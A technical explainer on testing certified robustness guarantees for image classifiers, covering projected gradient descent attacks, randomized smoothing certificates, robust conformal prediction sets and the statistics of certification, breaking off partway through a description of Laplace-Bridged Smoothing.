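# Testing Certified Robustness Guarantees with Adversarial Attacks

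## Certificates, prediction sets and adversarial attacks

Image classifiers make mistakes on deliberately altered images, even when the changes are too small to see. One response is a certified classifier, which comes with a proof that small changes to an input cannot alter its answer. Another is a certified prediction set, which lists several possible labels instead of one and comes with a proof that, even after small changes to the input, the list contains the true label with a stated probability. Ordinary prediction sets lack this guarantee. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) built ordinary sets to contain the true label 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The sets met this target on unaltered photographs, but contained the true label 27.27% of the time on attacked ones.

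The theorem behind the 90% figure is correct, but it assumes that the test image comes from the same source as the images used to set up the method. An attacked image violates this assumption, so a guarantee that covers attacks needs a stronger theorem.

### Adversarial perturbations and projected gradient descent

The clean input x is the original image, and the received input x̃ = x + δ is the image the system sees. The difference δ is an adversarial perturbation if an attacker chooses it to make the system err. A guarantee has to limit δ, since an attacker free to replace the whole image could always succeed. The usual limit for images is the ℓ2 ball of radius r around x, which contains all inputs x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r. The Euclidean length ‖x̃ − x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value.

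Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Gendler and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.125. On the same scale, a perturbation that large, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by about half a brightness level.

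The radius is one part of the threat model, which defines what the attacker may do and know. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a typical threat model, in which the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters and has the clean input, but cannot predict the random numbers the system will draw when it processes the image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, frame the search for a good perturbation as maximising the classifier's loss over the allowed set. The loss grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label. Cross-entropy, the common choice, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Their standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at or near x and repeats three operations.

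1. **Gradient.** Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. **Step.** Move a fixed distance η in that direction, to z = current point + η·g/‖g‖₂.
3. **Projection.** If z lies outside the ball, pull it straight back to the surface, to x + r·(z − x)/‖z − x‖₂. Otherwise keep z.

*Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) divides the gradient by its length, which suits the ℓ2 ball. Mądry and colleagues mostly used the ℓ∞ ball, which limits the largest change to any single pixel, and for it they kept only the sign of each gradient entry. The step size also matters in practice. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sets it to 2r/T, so that T steps are just enough to cross a ball of radius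 r.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it found were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other attacks using only gradients would probably not do much better, but that an isolated, much higher peak could exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

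### Randomised smoothing

PGD works because a network's output can change a great deal when its input changes very slightly. Randomised smoothing removes these sharp changes by averaging. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs a base classifier, which can be any classifier, on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, drawn independently for each pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

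Behind the vote sits an average. Let h be a function that takes values between 0 and 1, for instance one that equals 1 when the base classifier returns "cat" and 0 when it does not. Its smoothed value at x is

p = E[h(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

which in this example is the probability that the base classifier says "cat" on a noisy copy. The function h could just as well be a confidence score, and that is how smoothing later becomes useful for prediction sets.

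Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, use voters to explain why p changes slowly even when h does not. The noisy copies of x are one population of voters, and the noisy copies of x̃ are another. If x and x̃ are close, the two populations are nearly the same, so their votes cannot differ by much. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the two noise distributions share about 80% of their probability, so no average of values between 0 and 1 can differ by more than about 0.2 between them. This bound holds however abruptly the base classifier's output changes. Cohen and colleagues describe large random perturbations that "drown out" small adversarial ones. The sizes fit this description, since at σ = 0.25 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, more than a hundred times the attacker's 0.125.

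The overlap argument does not use p. A better bound is the lowest smoothed value possible at x̃, a distance r from x, when all we know about h is that its smoothed value at x is p.

When the centre of the noise shifts from x to x̃, the ratio of the new density to the old rises steadily in the direction of δ. The most damaging h is therefore 1 on a half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, where the ratio is lowest, and 0 ahead of it. The boundary is placed so that the average of h at x is p. Any other function with the same p has some value ahead of the boundary and lacks an equal amount behind it. Moving that value behind the boundary keeps the average at x the same but lowers the average at x̃, so the other function was not the worst. Cohen and colleagues reach this conclusion with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical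 tests. Salman and colleagues use the exchange of value directly.

The rest is one-dimensional. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below a. So Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position. For the half-space to hold probability p under noise centred at x, its boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Seen from x̃, which is r further forward, the same boundary lies only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead. Dividing by σ gives the probability that remains:

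**Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).**

Every function with smoothed value p at x has at least this smoothed value everywhere in the ball of radius r. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the upper bound. Salman and colleagues express the same fact by saying that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

With r/σ = 0.5 again, a smoothed value of 0.99 can fall no lower than 0.97, and a value of 0.9 no lower than 0.78. A value of 0.6 might fall to 0.40. If p is the probability of the winning label and its lower bound stays above one half, no other label can overtake it, so the smoothed classifier provably gives the same answer throughout the ball. At this radius, the bound certifies a label with probability 0.9 but not one with 0.6.

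Cohen and colleagues proved that this bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities at x alone. The bound is exact for a linear base classifier, but real networks are not linear, and it can be far too cautious for a particular network. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that returns 0.55 at every point. No attack can change its average, but at r/σ = 0.5 the bound allows the average to fall to 0.35.

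More noise makes the smoothed value change more slowly, but the base classifier then has to recognise images through that noise. Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy images for this reason, and at high σ it recognises fewer of them. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so an evaluator estimates it from m noise samples and has to allow for the error of the estimate.

### Split conformal prediction

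The sets that failed in the CIFAR-10 experiment came from split conformal prediction, which turns any classifier's output into a set of labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the method using a score for how badly a label fits. The version here reverses the sign, so a higher score means a better fit.

1. **Score.** Using a classifier trained on separate data, choose a conformity score s(x, y) that measures how well label y fits input x.
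2. **Calibration quantile.** Compute the score of the true label for each of n labelled clean images, the calibration set. For a target coverage of 1 − α, let k be α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, and let the threshold q be the k-th smallest of the n scores.
3. **Set.** For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≥ q.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, k is 10, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest calibration score. If k is 0, which at a 90% target happens with fewer than nine calibration images, there is no threshold and the method returns all labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats this as the trivial case, since a set of all labels always contains the right one.

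The guarantee requires exchangeability. A list of random items is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution, so an item's position carries no information. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed collection.

Coverage then follows from counting ranks. Suppose we add the new image, with its true label, to the 99 calibration images and compute all 100 scores. If the images are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Ties can only raise the coverage. The set leaves out the true label exactly when the new score is among the ten lowest, which has probability 10/100. In general, the coverage is 1 − k/(n + 1), or equivalently ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1). *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the second form. The coverage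 is never below 1 − α, and without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

A poor classifier still gives prediction sets with 90% coverage, but the sets are large. The 90% is an average over random draws of the calibration set and the test image together, so it is not guaranteed for any particular image or type of image.

Any score gives valid coverage, but the choice of score affects which labels end up in the prediction sets. Two scores recur in work on attacks, both computed from the softmax output of a neural network. The softmax assigns each label y a number π_y(x) between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1.

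The **softmax score** is the classifier's probability for the label, s(x, y) = π_y(x), so the set consists of all labels with probability at least q. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) object in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that one threshold has to serve both easy and hard images. With q = 0.2, an easy image with 0.98 on one label gets a set of one label. A hard image with 0.1 on each of ten labels gets an empty set, although this is where a user most needs a long list. Average coverage can still be 90%, because higher coverage on easy images offsets lower coverage on hard ones.

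Romano and colleagues proposed the **adaptive score** (APS, for adaptive prediction sets) to deal with this. In the present sign convention it is

s(x, y) = 1 − [ρ(x, y) + u·π_y(x)],

where ρ(x, y) is the total probability of all labels that the classifier ranks above y, and u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their worked example has three labels with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Taking u = 0.5, the second label scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the first scores 1 − (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.25, and the third scores 1 − (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the second and first labels, which between them hold 0.9 of the probability. In effect the rule goes down the ranking and adds labels until it has collected enough probability, so it stops early on easy images and late on hard ones. The random u settles what to do with the borderline label, and *Optimal Conformal Prediction under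 Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that its purpose is to make the coverage exactly 1 − α. The more even coverage costs something in size: in the experiments of Gendler and colleagues, adaptive sets were larger than softmax sets.

### How an attack breaks exchangeability

The rank argument requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that swapping it with any of them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. An attack violates this condition because the calibration images are clean and the new image has been deliberately altered. Its score is then no longer equally likely to hold each rank.

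Many shifts in data would disturb the ranks haphazardly, but PGD does more harm because it pushes the true label's score down. The softmax conformity score is π_y(x) for the true label y, and the cross-entropy loss is −log π_y(x), so every step that raises the loss lowers the score that the set compares with q. The threshold q stays fixed at the value calibrated on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 90% of true labels scored at least q on clean images, but about 73% scored below it after the attack.

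One might attack the calibration images in the same way and recompute the threshold. If the same procedure alters every image, the list is exchangeable again and the theorem holds, but only for that procedure. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses more steps or a different loss. A guarantee against every perturbation in the ball needs a limit on how far any of them could lower the score. The half-space bound gives such a limit for a smoothed score, but a raw network score has no useful one. Gendler and colleagues used this bound to combine the two methods, loosening the threshold by the largest drop that an attacker could cause. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes their paper as the start of a line of work that has since tried to make such sets smaller without losing the coverage.

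### Attacks bound from above, certificates from below

The true worst-case accuracy of a classifier on a test set at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point in the ball of radius r around the input. Evaluators usually can't compute this value exactly, so they can only bound it from above and below.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A successful attack finds an input in the ball that the classifier gets wrong, which proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. When an attack fails, the classifier may still be wrong at a point the attack did not try. Mądry and colleagues note that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most adversarial example.

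A certificate closes in from below. It is sound, meaning that if it approves an input, no perturbation in the ball changes the answer. It is generally not complete. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, a refusal does not imply that the input is vulnerable, and the function that returns 0.55 everywhere shows how a refusal can be groundless. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed worst-case accuracy, and the three quantities stand in order:

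certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Likewise, for prediction sets, the guaranteed coverage is at most the coverage under attack. This relation holds between probabilities, so the coverage measured under attack on a finite test set can fall slightly below the guarantee by chance.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be wide. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 for a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. An attack that changes nothing leaves accuracy at 67%, so worst-case accuracy lies between 49% and 67%. A better attack could lower the upper figure and a sharper proof could raise the lower one, but nobody can tell from the gap alone whether the attack or the proof is too weak. When Salman and colleagues improved their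 attack on smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, measured accuracy fell towards the certified figure, although the classifiers and certificates had not changed.

If accuracy under attack is clearly below certified accuracy, there must be an error in the proof, the code or the evaluator's comparison. The comparison should be checked first, because accuracy under attack is guaranteed to be at least as high as certified accuracy only when both figures concern the same system and the same set of perturbations. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares an ℓ2 certificate with an attack that has an ℓ∞ limit of the same numerical size, and rightly calls the comparison a consistency check and no replacement for the formal guarantee. Changing each of 100 features by 0.05 respects an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, but the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.5, ten times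 what an ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.05 covers. Such an attack could defeat the classifier without contradicting the certificate.

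## Stating what a guarantee covers before testing it

Before attacking a certified system, an evaluator should write its guarantee out as a sentence that a test could contradict. The sentence has to give the inputs it applies to, the perturbations the attacker may use, the random draws behind any probability, and the chance that the guarantee itself is wrong. "Certified at radius 0.5" leaves out most of this. For the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, the full version would be:

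*For this image x, with probability at least 0.999 over the noise samples drawn for the certificate, the smoothed classifier returns the label c at every input less than 0.5 away from x.*

Guarantees for prediction sets have the same parts but fill them in differently, and some that sound alike are far apart in strength.

### Label stability at one input

The guarantee about image x is pointwise, meaning that it holds for each input separately. Its probability is only over the noise samples used to compute the certificate, so successes on other photographs cannot offset a failure on one.

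A stable label can still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier consistently labels a cat as a dog, the label "dog" gets a certificate too. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the classifier labels correctly.

A real system can only estimate the smoothed classifier's vote, so Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains unless the leading label is clearly ahead of the runner-up. With probability at least 0.999, it either abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's label. Each prediction therefore has its own failure probability, separate from the certificate's.

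An evaluator has to decide before testing whether an abstention counts as a failure, because an attacker may be able to cause abstentions even inside the certified radius. At some point just inside that radius, the winning label may have barely more than half the vote. The certificate is still true there, but the system will mostly abstain. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 noise samples and 1% with 10,000, and an attacker could make it abstain much more often.

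### Coverage for every perturbation

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, state the usual guarantee for robust prediction sets as

Pr[ y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ in the ball around x ] ≥ 1 − α,

where y is the true label and C(x̃) is the prediction set for the received input. Like the guarantee for ordinary prediction sets, this one is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs. At a 90% target, one image in ten may have no protection at all, and these could all be of one kind, such as photographs taken at night.

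If "for every" is inside the probability, the attacker can look at each image and choose a perturbation δ to suit it. If it is outside, the statement could mean that the attacker must use the same δ on every image, which is a much weaker threat.

The formula becomes ambiguous if the sets are random, as they are with the adaptive score, because x̃ alone no longer determines whether the set contains y. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, therefore let the attacker choose, for each image, the perturbation that minimises the probability of coverage over the system's random draws. The average of these minimum probabilities over images must be at least 1 − α. In this version, the attacker chooses the perturbation before the system draws its random numbers.

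### Coverage averaged over perturbations

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the attacker with chance. Their guarantee is

Pr[ y ∈ C(x + δ) ] ≥ 1 − α,

where δ comes at random from a fixed distribution inside the ball, independently of the image. Suppose every image keeps its true label under 95% of perturbations, but every image also has some perturbation that removes it. Coverage averaged over perturbations is then 95%, and coverage against an attacker who finds the bad ones is zero. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, accordingly describe the averaged guarantee as a relaxed version of the adversarial one. Sets that meet the stronger guarantee also meet the weaker one, but not the other way round.

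The weaker guarantee allows smaller prediction sets. Ghosh and colleagues' method splits the coverage target between images and perturbations. For 90% coverage, it might choose a threshold at which 95% of images keep their true label in the set under at least 94.7% of perturbations, because 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. Under random perturbations, its sets on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet had about 20 fewer labels on average than those from Gendler and colleagues' method. With adaptive scores, the sets from Gendler and colleagues' method had about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet.

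A further theorem allows the perturbations at test time to follow a different distribution from those used in calibration, if the difference d is small. The method must then raise the required share of perturbations per image by d. Since a share cannot exceed 1, a 90% target allows a d of at most 0.1. If d is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any group of perturbations, an attacker who always picks the most damaging perturbation has a d close to 1, because random noise almost never produces that perturbation.

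Ghosh and colleagues evaluated the two situations separately, using 128 random perturbations per image for the first and a PGD attack for the second. Under PGD, a variant of their method stayed within about two percentage points of the target. This result is evidence only about the PGD attack they ran, and the averaged guarantee does not extend it to other attacks.

### Coverage after calibrating on attacked images

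Calibrating on attacked images restores exchangeability if the attacker uses the same procedure at test time. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* studies what happens when the test attack is stronger or weaker than the calibration attack. It relaxes the requirement of exact coverage and seeks the range of test attack strengths that keep coverage within a band around the target, for example between 87% and 93%.

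For small perturbations and smoothly distributed scores, the width of this range depends on the tolerance and on how sensitive the network is to its input. A stronger calibration attack moves the range towards stronger test attacks without widening it. The experiments only partly match this, because with calibration attacks of 8 and 16 brightness levels per pixel value, the range moved upwards but also widened.

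The theory assumes ℓ2 attacks along the gradient of the loss, and the experiments used a single gradient step with an ℓ∞ limit. Other kinds of attack remain an open question. Choosing the calibration strength also requires guessing the test strength, which the defender does not know.

### What the attacker knows

In the usual threat model for smoothing, the attacker knows everything except the noise that the system will draw when the input arrives. Keeping the weights, the threshold or the noise level secret as well would not strengthen the proof, because the half-space bound holds for any base classifier.

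The noise must be hidden from the attacker because the score averaged over the noise changes slowly as the input moves, while the score of a single noisy copy does not. If the attacker knows the draw ε, then s(x̃ + ε, y) is the raw network's score at a shifted input, and PGD works on it as it would on any undefended network.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* shows the problem most clearly, because its method adds noise to each input only once and relies on a stricter calibration target for protection. Suppose that, for some image, each perturbation in the ball removes the true label under at most 5% of noise draws. An attacker then succeeds at most 5% of the time against fresh noise, whichever perturbation they choose. But the draws that remove the label can differ from one perturbation to another, so an attacker who has seen the draw can look for a perturbation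 that defeats it, and may find one every time. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that if the noise is fixed "the adversary can break coverage". The threshold can still be public, since the bound in their proof holds for each fixed calibration set and its noise, so only the test noise has to be new.

Using more noise samples does not restore the proof, because an average over 100 known draws is still an ordinary function of the input, which an attacker can optimise against. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about smoothing with a fixed, known random seed. But it also finds that attacks succeeded about equally often with and without knowledge of the noise when the classifier used at least five noisy copies. An evaluator could therefore run a reasonable attack and see no sign that the certificate was no longer justified.

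A guarantee that relies on fresh random noise applies to each submission separately. If a prediction set has a 10% chance of missing the true label on some image, an attacker who can submit that image 20 times, with new noise each time, has an 88% chance of at least one miss. The noise also has to follow the stated distribution. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers an attacker who can make the computed certified radius too large or too small by tampering with the random number generator.

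Most guarantees for prediction sets assume clean calibration data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) proves a separate guarantee for when an attacker has altered a limited number of calibration images or labels. Such an attacker tries to raise the threshold so that the sets leave out true labels even on clean test images.

### The inverted ball

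A threat model defines what an attacker can turn a clean input x into, but a deployed system has only the received input x̃. To decide whether to keep a label, the system can compute an upper bound on the score that the label could have had at the clean input. The bound must hold for every input that the attacker could have turned into x̃. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call the set of these inputs the inverted ball.

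With an ℓ2 limit the distinction makes no difference, because x̃ is within r of x exactly when x is within r of x̃. It matters for binary data, where the limits on adding and deleting bits can differ. Suppose the attacker may delete up to two ones but add none. The attacker turns 1110 into 1000. Applying the same rule to the received input gives only 1000 and 0000, so a bound over these two would not cover the clean input. The system has to swap the limits and consider inputs that add up to two ones and delete none, which include 1110.

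A system can avoid the inversion by doing its worst-case calculation during calibration. Starting from clean calibration images, it finds how low an attacker could push each true label's score, then sets the threshold from these lowered scores. This calculation uses the original ball. An evaluator should check which ball a method uses, because the wrong one invalidates the guarantee even if every other step is right.

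### What would refute each claim

To break a certificate of label stability, an attacker needs a point inside the certified radius where the smoothed classifier returns a different label. A wrong majority in one run isn't enough, because even if the correct label holds 52% of the vote, its rival will win about three in ten runs with 100 noise samples. An attack that tries many points will soon find such a run. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier attack on smoothing certificates and calls for a significant gap between the votes. The evaluator can keep the perturbation fixed after the attack and recount the votes with new noise. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) adds that no attack on a randomised defence succeeds on every draw, so the evaluator needs to define success before starting.

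Even a confirmed break may be a failure that the guarantee allows. If 1,000 certificates use independent noise and each has the maximum allowed failure probability of 0.001, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. The chance of ten or more is about one in ten million, so ten breaks would be strong evidence of an error in the proof or the code. In practice the expected number should be below one because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a certificate can be false only for an image that is not robust at the stated radius, and for each such image the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.001. Repeating the certification with new noise is a useful check on a single break, because a bug will probably produce the false certificate again, while an unlucky draw is very unlikely to recur.

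The same reasoning gives a lower bound on certified accuracy that allows for false certificates. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images, and the correction lowers this by about one percentage point at 99.9% confidence.

Marginal coverage is harder to refute, since a 90% guarantee permits a tenth of the sets to miss. The evaluator needs a shortfall too large to attribute to chance. With 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so chance could easily explain 89% coverage under attack, but 80% would be very hard to explain that way. Any attack within the ball can provide this evidence against the worst-case guarantee, provided the attacker knows only what the guarantee allows. If a method requires fresh noise, a shortfall does not count against it when the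 test code reuses the attack's random seed to build the prediction sets.

If a guarantee is for coverage averaged over perturbations, only a coverage shortfall under the stated noise distribution counts against it, so a successful PGD attack does not contradict it. To refute a guarantee of coverage after calibration on attacked images, an evaluator has to show that coverage falls short under the same attack at the same strength. The claim about a range of strengths is difficult to test because its proof holds in the limit of small attacks and the width of the range depends on properties of the network that the evaluator would have to estimate.

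*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* contains another mismatch between an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ2 guarantee. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Gendler and colleagues' method fell below its target coverage under an ℓ∞ attack of 8 brightness levels. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by that much produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, nearly fourteen times the radius of 0.125 that Gendler and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The result shows that the method can fail against larger perturbations, but it would refute the guarantee only if the prediction sets were built to withstand an ℓ2 radius that large.

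## Computing a certificate for a smoothed classifier

In practice, the half-space bound must use an estimate of a label's share of the noisy votes. Cohen and colleagues' procedure allows for the chance that this estimate is too high.

### The certification procedure

For an input x and a noise level σ, the procedure has four steps.

1. **Choose a label.** Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label, c.
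2. **Count its votes.** Run the base classifier on m new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the label c.
3. **Bound the share.** From this count, compute a lower bound L on the true share of c. The bound may exceed the true share with probability at most β, the failure probability, usually 0.001.
4. **Convert or abstain.** If L is above one half, return c with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

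The radius in step 4 is the distance at which the half-space lower bound on the share of c falls to one half. With L = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose c received k of the m votes. For any share p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of k or more votes. The bound L is the lowest p for which this probability exceeds β. If 90% of 100,000 votes go to c, L is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. If 90% of 1,000 votes go to c, L drops to about 0.867 and the radius to 0.56. The failure probability β matters much less. With 100,000 samples, making β a thousand times smaller shortens the radius from 0.632 to 0.628.

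The procedure needs two batches because the binomial calculation requires the label to be fixed before the count. Suppose two labels each have exactly half the vote, so no radius is justified. If an evaluator counts one batch and then bounds whichever label came out ahead, an unusually high count for either label produces a false certificate, which doubles the chance of error. With a separate first batch, only a high count for the label already chosen can produce a false certificate. A wrong choice in the first batch does not weaken the guarantee, because if the chosen label has less than half the vote, the procedure abstains except with probability β.

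The procedure also assumes that all votes not won by c could go to a single rival. If c has 45% of the vote and eleven other labels have 5% each, the procedure therefore abstains, although the exact shares would justify a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up.

### Certified accuracy and the limit on the radius

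One run over a test set gives certified accuracy at every radius. The evaluator records the certified radius of each correctly classified image, then plots, for each radius r, the share of all test images whose recorded radius exceeds r. This share never increases as r grows. Abstentions and misclassifications count as failures at every radius.

In the plots of Cohen and colleagues, each curve falls gradually and then drops suddenly to zero. The drop comes from the sample size. Even if all m votes go to c, the Clopper–Pearson bound is only β^(1/m), so no image can have a radius above

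σΦ⁻¹(β^(1/m)).

With β = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 1.5σ for 100 samples, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000, 3.8σ for 100,000 and 4.3σ for a million. Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. If the base classifier never errs on noisy copies of an image, the smoothed classifier is robust at any distance from that image, but the certified radius is the same as for any other image with a unanimous vote.

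### Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

The limit is proportional to σ, so large radii need strong noise, which costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 samples per image and a base classifier trained separately for each noise level. The percentages are certified accuracy at six radii:

| σ | Largest possible radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
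|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Here σ = 0.25 is slightly better than σ = 0.5 at a radius of 0.25 but clearly worse at 0.75. Larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so the best σ also depends on resolution.

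The limit provides a quick check on published figures. A summary table in the same paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for a radius of 2 on ImageNet, but the limit for σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples is 1.91. The detailed results show a certified accuracy of 0% at that radius for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.

An evaluator should choose σ for the radius of interest and use it for every input. The proof compares votes at x with votes at x̃ under the same noise, so a system that picks the most favourable σ for each image loses the guarantee. Taking the best entry in each column of the table is also misleading, because no single classifier achieves all of those entries.

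More samples help when the target radius is close to the limit or when an image's vote share is close to the required share. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a share above 84.1%. An image with 90% of the vote passes with 1,000 samples, but an image with 85% typically fails with 10,000 and passes with 100,000.

With 100,000 samples per image, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours on one graphics card, and certifying the 500 ImageNet images they used takes about 15 hours. A prediction without a certificate needs only 100 samples and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

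### Exact bounds and early stopping

The Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) points out that no count can rule out a share above β^(1/m). The bound is therefore never wrong for such a share, although the guarantee allows it to be wrong with probability β. With 100 samples, this affects every share above about 93%.

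His remedy is to draw a random number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and, when calculating the probability of k or more votes, multiply the probability of exactly k votes by W. This makes the failure probability exactly β for every true share, and Voráček proves that no other valid bound is tighter. For most images the gain is small. After 100,000 unanimous votes, W = 0.5 raises the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. But about 2% of draws give a unanimous image a radius above 4σ, so the curve tails off instead of dropping suddenly. When W is below 0.001, the bound for a unanimous vote is 1 and the radius is infinite, which uses up the permitted failures. The evaluator must draw W once per image and keep it, since redrawing until the radius looks good would make false certificates common.

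Voráček also proposes using a confidence sequence to save samples. The standard procedure fixes m in advance, which wastes work if the first few votes already show that the image will fail. The evaluator also can't add more samples after a disappointing result, because the first attempt has used the whole failure probability. A confidence sequence gives a bound after every sample, and all of these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − β, so the evaluator can stop early or keep sampling.

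One construction updates the bound only when the number of samples reaches a power of two. At 2^k samples it allocates β/(k(k+1)) of the failure probability, and these amounts add up to β over all k from 1 upwards. A target radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a share above 84.1%. After 64 unanimous votes the bound is 84.7%, so the evaluator can stop. The bound would have been 89.8% if the evaluator had fixed 64 samples in advance, but this loss is small compared with the 99,936 samples saved by stopping early.

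*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) timed one of Voráček's confidence sequences against the standard procedure. The confidence sequence took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was almost the same, at 40.9% against 41.4% on CIFAR-10 and 45.6% against 45.4% on ImageNet. The faster method's guarantee is just as strong, so an evaluator who only needs a decision at one radius has little reason to use a fixed 100,000 samples.

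### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues go further and don't run the network on noisy copies at all. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, instead calculates how the noise should affect the network's output, using three successive approximations.

1. **Linear features.** Near x, it treats the output of every layer but the last as a linear function of the input, using the derivatives at x.
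2. **Gaussian logits.** It then treats the logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities, as Gaussian. Their spread comes from the input noise and from an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
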